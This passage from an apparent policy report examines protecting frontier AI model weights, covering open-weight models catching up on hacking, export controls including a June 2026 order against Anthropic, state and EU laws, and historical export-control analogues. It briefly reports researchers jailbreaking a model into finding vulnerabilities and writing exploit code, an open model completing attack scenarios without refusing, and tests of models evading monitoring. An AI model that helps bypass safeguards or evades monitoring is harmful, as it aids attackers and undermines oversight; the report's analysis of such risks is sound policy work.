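| ISL1 and ISL2 | Applies ordinary good security and shares information only with staff who need it |
| ISL3 | Classifies its methods formally, separates its networks and watches for dishonest insiders |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Moves research into isolated facilities, vets staff intensively and restricts remote work, travel and communication |

Limits on outgoing data help protect a two-terabyte file but do almost nothing to protect an idea that fits into a few lines of code. RAND therefore relies on dividing research into compartments, so that few people know a complete method and few computers store one. Experts rated threats such as recruiting an employee as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Employees can also reveal methods by accident, in conversation or in a conference talk.

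Stricter compartments slow research sharply, because researchers often make progress by discussing each other's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could start on ISL1 to ISL3 today, while ISL4 and ISL5 may need government support and years of preparation. Even a company with excellent weight security will therefore probably leak methods to a determined state, which limits how long its lead can last.

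### What a temporary restriction can achieve

AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Mythos Preview is the clearest test of this so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

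GLM-5.3 then matched Mythos Preview on at least one important test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the results of attacks on the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50, a difference that could easily be chance. By this measure, the restriction held for 116 to 146 days, depending on which day in August Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In May, Dario Amodei had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

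Anthropic produced the Chrome results and has a commercial interest in warning about a free competitor. Barry's estimate of a longer lag for GLM-5.3 draws on many more tests, so the model probably caught up on the skill Anthropic tested before it caught up on hacking in general. A separate test by Irregular supports the broader concern. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios and completed three, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

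Finding a flaw protects people only after the fix reaches their computers. Until then, attackers can use a public fix to locate the flaw. In an October study by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A head start of a few months is therefore most useful to organisations that install updates quickly, and of little use to those that take longer than the head start to install them.

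ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* argues that restricting access to American models has moved the frontier elsewhere without reducing attacks. Chinese developers now lead in open weights, but they were publishing strong models long before April 2026, so the restriction probably did not cause their lead. The paper's stronger argument is that those who draw up a list of approved defenders can't anticipate who will be attacked next.

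### Whether theft still matters

Stealing a model can give a criminal group an advantage even if an equivalent will soon be free. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the debate over access to Mythos was moot because open models had closed the gap, but this was premature. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the best open model at the time, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. A group that stole Mythos Preview in June would have had about two months with a hacking ability that no open model offered.

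By December the argument was much stronger for that model. Anyone who wants to attack browsers can download GLM-5.3, so a thief would gain little by stealing an eight-month-old model from Anthropic. The value of a theft depends on the model's age. The next table assumes that the developer finishes a model two months before releasing it and that an open equivalent appears six and a half months after release, the middle of Barry's estimate.

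| When the thief copies the weights | Time before an open equivalent appears |
|---|---|
| On completion, two months before release | 8.5 months |
| On release | 6.5 months |
| Three months after release | 3.5 months |
| Seven months after release | None |

A shorter gap reduces every figure in the table, but the developer always has a newest model, and that model remains the most valuable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 by early December. An intruder who remained in its systems could have copied each in turn and stayed months ahead of the public. The company therefore has to protect its latest work permanently, even though it can relax its protection of individual old files.

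The difference in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, a model with a lead of six and a half months can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as its followers can. With AISI's more recent estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, the same lead means tasks 2.6 times as long. Stealing the newest model could therefore become more rewarding even if followers stay the same number of months behind.

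Followers may also stop publishing their weights. Alibaba has already kept one of its stronger models closed, and better defences against distillation could slow others. A government that steals weights would get them regardless of what rivals release, and would also get models the developer never intended to sell.

Before relaxing protection on an old model, a developer should check that an open model matches it in the abilities that made it dangerous, rather than on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score does not measure whether it could help someone make a virus. The developer should also consider whether customers still use the old model, since a thief with a private copy could look for ways around its safeguards without the developer noticing.

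## Judging government controls on weights

Governments can overrule developers' own promises and licences. The US government has tried twice to control frontier models through export law. It abandoned the first attempt two days before companies had to comply and lifted the second after 18 days. California and the European Union instead require developers to set out how they protect their weights, but largely let them decide how much protection is enough.

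### How an export licence works for a file

US export law covers software and technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items. A company exporting a listed item checks whether the destination and recipient require a licence and whether an exception applies. If it needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which can approve, refuse or attach conditions.

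Uploading a weights file from California to a server in Singapore is an export. Forwarding it from Singapore to Malaysia is a re-export, and giving it to another company within Singapore is an in-country transfer. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. A German engineer on a work visa in San Francisco may therefore need a licence to open a file that an American colleague can open freely. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose.

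Files don't pass through customs when they leave the country, so the government relies on the company to know who can open them. This is manageable for weights, because a company that follows RAND's limit of 20 people able to copy them could check those people's passports in an afternoon. Checking users is much harder for a service that has hundreds of millions of them.

A licence requirement does little against theft, because thieves would ignore it. At most, officials could require good security as a condition of granting a licence.

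### The rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that dealt mainly with chips but also added a control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A law firm's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, describes an exception for companies headquartered in certain allied countries. The exception would not have covered the London office of a Chinese company.

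The rule exempted open weights, so a developer that would have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one laboratory in Brazil could have published the same weights without one. Export law usually exempts published information, and officials had no way to recall models that were already public. But the exemption left the one irreversible decision, whether to publish, entirely to the developer.

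Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced compute resources* (2025) gave them a full year to comply with a few paragraphs. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The administration also said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime, so no company had to apply for a licence to export weights under it.

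### What a compute threshold catches

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a company can work out in advance whether it will cross one. A common approximation for the number of operations in the main training run is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. It would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

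Leading models can stay below that threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese account of his post. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said something similar about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and added that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

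If the January rule had survived, Anthropic could have exported the weights of most of its 2026 models without a licence, though it is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have been one of them. The rule would also not have covered GLM-5.3, however much computing power Z.ai had used to train it. That open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome.

A compute threshold can also flag the wrong models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more training data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

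A fixed threshold also gets weaker each year. Epoch AI estimated that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability about every eight months. If that rate has continued, a developer in January 2027 could match a 10²⁶-operation model from January 2025 with an eighth of the computing power. To keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold would need to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations by then.

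In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike raw compute, it reflects efficiency gains in that stage. But Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it leaves out everything developers do afterwards. By this measure, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart.

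Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's general index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that applied to models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its results. This training can greatly improve a model's ability without changing its loss. Kaplan also warned that limiting only the first stage of training would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores.

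Kaplan would combine several checks, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. Tests like these measure what lawmakers are worried about. However, a developer can run them only once it has a model, and by then there are weights to steal. The results can also be ambiguous, as they were in Anthropic's biology tests.

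Governments could therefore use a low compute threshold to determine which developers have to run tests, and use the results to set how much protection the weights need. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this, though it doesn't tie test results to a particular level of security. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission add models trained with less compute, based on their capabilities.

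### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It asked agencies to create a framework in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly ruled out using the framework to require licences for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

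Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

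The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of this concern.

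Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Even a reliable check at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a foreign employee might use a controlled model through a company's sales software or an automated agent that passes requests to it.

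Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic wanted its models back on sale, so these results need an independent check. If they are right, the order withdrew a model for doing something that customers could still do with several others.

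More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter on 14 June supporting Anthropic. Four days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, set out in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

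On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the requirements again. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had received no public order, so the letter to Anthropic may already have influenced the company's competitors.

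The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. The company promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government tests, and give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

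None of these published commitments deals with the security of the weights. The order restricted who could use the models, and for two weeks it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from them, but it did not require the company to move, encrypt or better guard the weights. They were no harder to steal on 1 July than on 11 June, unless Anthropic had improved its security for other reasons.

### Whether the order was lawful

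Commerce made its demand in an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for exports that would otherwise not need one. The department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China, and does not publish them. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

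The letter relied on two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The second allows BIS to require a licence when an item might be diverted to foreign military intelligence.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, sees three main problems with this. First, using a model over the internet has not normally counted as an export. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no software code or technology is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority to control remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that authority now.

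The second problem is that the letter did not name an item that Fable 5 was needed to develop, produce or use, as the definition of technology requires. Third, the military intelligence power applies to particular countries, yet the department used it to require licences worldwide.

The four House members also objected on procedural grounds, asking whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 law requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

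The government has a reasonable practical argument that a foreign intelligence service able to use a powerful hacking model over the internet gets much of the benefit without receiving the weights. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis. But the argument supports passing the Remote Access Security Act more than it supports acting as though Congress had already passed it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it, so a court may no longer need to decide the case.

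The objection about remote access would not apply to a licence requirement for weights, because sending someone the file is a transfer. A future rule covering only weights would therefore be easier to defend legally than the June order, especially if BIS published it and invited comments first.

Anthropic also objected to the standard, saying that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release a new one. Lutnick published no test that a model had to pass, so other developers could not tell whether they might receive a similar letter. According to Just Security, some observers suspected the administration of singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

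### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the largest developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for new models began |
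| Duty on weights | Publish and follow a framework that covers security for unpublished weights | Much the same, after amendments modelled on SB 53 | Say which attackers the security should stop, and put suitable measures in place |
| Security level named | None | None | None |
| Who checks | The state attorney general can sue; no compulsory outside audit | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |

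SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable. If a company's framework says that several people must approve access to the weights, and the company then lets one engineer copy them alone, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company decides what to promise, so a framework that offered only SL2 security, or that excluded insider threats as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does, could satisfy the duty if the company published and followed it.

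SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer would probably not have to report an intelligence service that copied a frontier model and kept it.

The EU Code goes further, requiring signatories to consider insiders as well as outside attackers who do not work for a state. A draft from March 2025 had set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each signatory set its own security goal. The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one with published weights. This exemption is sensible if developers compare dangerous abilities and not just general scores, since it saves them from spending money to protect what anyone can download. Meta declined to sign the Code. Companies that don't sign must still provide "adequate" cybersecurity under the AI Act,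 a requirement even less specific than the Code's.

Kaplan's figures show a weakness in the state laws. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, even if it is the best in the world at hacking. A company may choose to protect all its models equally, but the law requires a framework only for models above that threshold.

Illinois's legislature went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies this requirement as the main difference from the laws in California and New York. An audit could show whether a developer follows its framework, but without a fixed security level, the auditor would still be checking the company against its own promises.

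### Bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models. Democrats will control both houses from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects them to have difficulty passing AI legislation, partly because Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

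The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers weights in the most detail. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that includes security for unpublished weights, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would class any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or copying of them, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers would have to report these incidents to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, so a lack of reported thefts would be better evidence than it is now that none had happened.

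The bill doesn't specify a security level either, but the under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. These could include SL3 for models with certain abilities, and auditors could then check developers against RAND's list of 262 controls. The biggest developers would also need a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether their protections are good enough. Developers that broke the rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

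The bill uses the 10²⁶ threshold and would let the under secretary raise it but not lower it. It would also require the under secretary to take account of better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be outside its scope.

The FRONTIER Act would also give the Commerce Secretary a clearer emergency power than the one Lutnick claimed in June. The secretary could suspend a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. The secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify it at a hearing if the developer demanded one.

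The June order would probably have failed this test. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and it disregards information that anyone can already get elsewhere. Flaws that several public models could find would be weak evidence of the risk of such a catastrophe.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws.

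Other bills would affect weights less directly:

- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency test covered models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. It would tie release to tested ability, but weights are open to theft before testing starts.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. A developer can't switch off a stolen copy. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If regulators counted each model separately, a new one could not qualify on its release, when its weights are most valuable.
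- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state laws.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier House draft, from June, would have had the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the security of model weights. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but under the new bill the office would report on the market for verifiers instead. Restoring the audit would be a cheap way to find out how well companies protect their weights, and Congress could order it without first agreeing on a threshold.

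The administration is relying on a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. They agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The published milestones concern how models behave and include nothing about securing weights.

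### How late each measure came

The lag of a government measure is the time from the appearance of the capability that prompted it to the date the measure took effect. Laws rarely name the model that prompted them, so the table uses two starting points. The first is 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which set off much of the debate about regulating frontier models. The second is 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability led to the restrictions of 2026. The last row assumes Congress passes the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, which would make the first frameworks due a year later.

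| Measure | Date in force | Months after GPT-4 | Days after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 export rule | Never (due 15 May 2025) | 26, had it survived | −327, had it survived |
| EU AI Act duties and Code | 2 August 2025 | 29 | −248 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 34 | −96 |
| Export order to Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | 39 | 66 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 46 | 269 |
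| FRONTIER Act | 1 March 2028 (assumed) | 60 | 694 |

Legislation came two to four years after GPT-4. The June order came much faster, 66 days after Mythos Preview and three days after Fable 5 went on sale, because Lutnick used existing powers and skipped public consultation. However, the remedy he chose cut off every customer and rested on a doubtful reading of the law. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act quickly within clearer limits, but Congress would have to pass it before the next emergency.

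The EU and California were early by the measure in the last column, but the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on these models until 2 August 2026, 117 days after the release of Mythos Preview. Neither law made Anthropic raise its security when the model appeared, and its ASL-3 standard left state attackers out of scope both before and after April.

A stricter count of the lag runs from Mythos Preview until a law requires a stated level of protection for weights as dangerous as that model's. None of the measures in the table requires this, so the lag had reached 242 days by 5 December 2026. Even if the FRONTIER Act passes in March and the under secretary sets a level, developers might not have to publish their first frameworks until almost 23 months after Mythos Preview. By comparison, open-weight models have been matching closed ones at hacking within four to seven months.

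## How restrictions on earlier technologies were adjusted

Four government restrictions on earlier fast-changing technologies lasted long enough to show how such rules change over time. The United States limited exports of fast computers and strong encryption, and made nuclear weapons information secret by law. Britain banned skilled workers and textile machines from leaving the country. Officials usually loosened these rules because what they restricted had become common, and only occasionally tightened them because it had become more dangerous.

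When officials loosen a rule, the lag is the time between the event that undermined the rule and the date they changed it. Choosing that event takes judgement, and a different choice can change the lag by years.

### Fast computers

In the 1990s the US government worried that rival states would use American supercomputers to design weapons and break codes. It measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export machines above a threshold. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence, and Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

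Most of the thresholds in the table come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The first two thresholds defined a supercomputer for export purposes, and the rest applied to civilian buyers in the third tier. The last column shows how many of the fastest ordinary chips would be needed to reach each threshold if their speeds were simply added together.

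| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Fast ordinary chip (MTOPS) | Threshold in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | No figure | No figure |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | No figure | No figure |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 1,300 (late 1997) | 5 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 2,469 | 5 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 3,395 | 6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 7 to 9 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 6,100 | 14 |
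| January 2002 | 190,000 | 6,500 | 29 |

The export-control threshold for computers rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years. Some of that increase was overdue. In late 1997, the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) told Congress that many if not most personal computers were already faster than the "supercomputer" of 1992. But the later increases outpaced improvements in chips. Computing power at a given price doubles roughly every 18 months, which would have justified a 16-fold rise between January 1996 and January 2002, but the threshold rose 27-fold.

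The bureau based the thresholds mainly on what foreign buyers could get anyway. "We cannot control the uncontrollable," it concluded in its testimony. In 1995 it had estimated that controls could not work below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and that this floor would reach 7,000 in 1997. Even so, for four years, until January 2000, sales to military buyers in the third tier needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS upwards, a limit that was unenforceable throughout by the bureau's own estimate.

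Congress tightened the rules once, in November 1997. The bureau was then investigating four exports to Russia and China, and a Sun Microsystems computer that had reached a Chinese military research institute had just come back to the United States. The new law made exporters notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries, and gave agencies ten days to object. It also required officials to check where the machines ended up. From then until August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers for these countries, and only 141 needed a licence. The checks fell behind because the Chinese government decided when they could take place, and by January 2002 more than 700 were outstanding.

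The law also slowed later adjustments, because the president had to justify any higher notification level to Congress and then wait 180 days. For example, President Clinton reported to Congress on 30 August 2000, and the new level took effect on 26 February 2001 (Federal Register, *Revisions to License Exception CTP*, 2000). At the usual rate of progress, chips would have become about 26% faster during the wait.

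The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor and now the Government Accountability Office, criticised nearly every increase. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 loosening relied on a Stanford University study that had not shown these computers to be uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) objected that the government justified higher thresholds by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. The government cited German and Japanese manufacturers as rival suppliers, but both countries had their own export controls.

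GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system of computer export controls ineffective. Buyers could link many small, unlicensed computers into a cluster. An official advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold of August 2000. MTOPS had also become a poor measure, since it depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and neglected how quickly data moved between chips and memory. GAO also found that the government had told Congress about only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers below the new threshold.

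The increase of January 2002 drew the opposite complaint, that it had come too early. The government said ten companies would soon be selling 32-chip servers that ran at about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the companies for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that one was making such a server, others had no plans to do so before 2003, and some had no plans at all. The prediction had come from the industry that wanted the change. Defence officials told GAO that the government had set the new limit according to the market and what it thought it could control. Computers at or below that limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

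These two complaints are compatible. Clusters weakened the rule, but they were hard to operate without a manufacturer's software, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that they did not match a single powerful machine. A licence requirement could still have slowed a weapons programme somewhat. GAO's lasting objection was that nobody had worked out by how much, although the law required the president to assess the effect on national security. The State Department conceded gaps in the analysis but maintained that clustering had made effective control impossible.

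The United States also acted alone in raising its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS. Its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, kept theirs at 28,000. The US government used MTOPS until 2006, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with a formula based on trillions of operations per second and removed the special section on high-performance computers from the export rules. GAO had called MTOPS outdated more than five years earlier.

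### Encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker who tries r keys per second finds the right one after an average of

T = 2ⁿ⁻¹ / r.

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the attacker's work, so going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. But encrypting a message with a 128-bit key takes the user little more computing than with a 40-bit one.

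The US government treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes. In the early 1990s, it generally let companies sell commercial products abroad only if their keys had no more than 40 bits, because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. This limit made sense as long as governments could break such keys and few others could, but ordinary computers were becoming able to break them too.

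In 1995 two French graduate students broke a 40-bit key in a few days with idle computers at their school. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated that a programmable chip on a $400 card could do the same in five hours, at eight cents a key. They recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that must stay secret for 20 years. The longer key allows for computing power doubling every 18 months, or about 13.3 times in 20 years. They rounded this up to 14 extra bits, then rounded the total of 89 up to 90.

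The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government relaxed its restrictions on encryption exports in stages. From late 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a "key recovery" system within two years that would let the authorities obtain a spare key. Businesses and privacy groups objected to the spare keys, and in 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products.

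By then 56-bit keys were no longer safe either. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard since 1977, used keys of that length, and officials had claimed that breaking one message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights non-profit, broke a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after searching only about a quarter of the possibilities, which was somewhat lucky. In January 1999, EFF and volunteers around the world broke a DES key in less than 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

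The next table applies the formula to EFF's 1998 machine, assuming it could test other ciphers as fast as DES.

| Key length | Average time to break | General export to businesses abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 6 seconds | Allowed in the early 1990s |
| 56 bits | 4.7 days | From late 1996 with a promise of key recovery, from 1998 without |
| 64 bits | 3.3 years | January 2000 |
| 90 bits | 220 million years | January 2000 |
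| 128 bits | 60 billion billion years | January 2000 |

The last three dates come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which let companies export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users once the product had passed a technical review. Exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained banned.

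The lag was 18 months counting from EFF's machine, and more than four years counting from the French students' test. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, a technical paper from 1999, assumes that DES was secure enough for business only until 1982, which would put the start of the lag much earlier. If the key length needed for the same security grows by one bit every 18 months, a 40-bit key, which is 16 bits shorter than a DES key, would have been secure enough only until 1958. The 1982 date is an assumption, but even if it is ten years too early, the 40-bit limit was far out of date when the students tested it.

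The export restriction could also weaken Americans' own security. Encryption is mainly a means of defence, and American companies said it was impractical to develop separate products for home and abroad. The restriction did not keep DES out of foreign hands either. A survey that EFF cited found DES in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones.

### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of that material to generate power. Restricted Data is what lawyers call "born secret". It is secret from the moment somebody writes it down or works it out, even if that person has never worked for the government, and it stays secret until officials decide to release it. Ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official classifies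 it.

Under such a rule, protection never has to wait for someone to notice that a new idea is dangerous, agree on a threshold or run a test. Those who want to publish have to act, so any delay leaves too much secret instead of too little.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 soon caused problems. It ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, and the two countries resumed full cooperation only in 1958. American companies could not develop nuclear power on their own account until 1954, when Congress rewrote the act and opened some of the information to them. This was the first major loosening of the restrictions, eight years after the act passed.

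The rule also conflicts with free speech. In March 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had compiled it from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The order held for about six months, until a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information in September and the government dropped its case. The magazine then published the article, and no higher court ever ruled on whether the US constitution allows information to be born secret.

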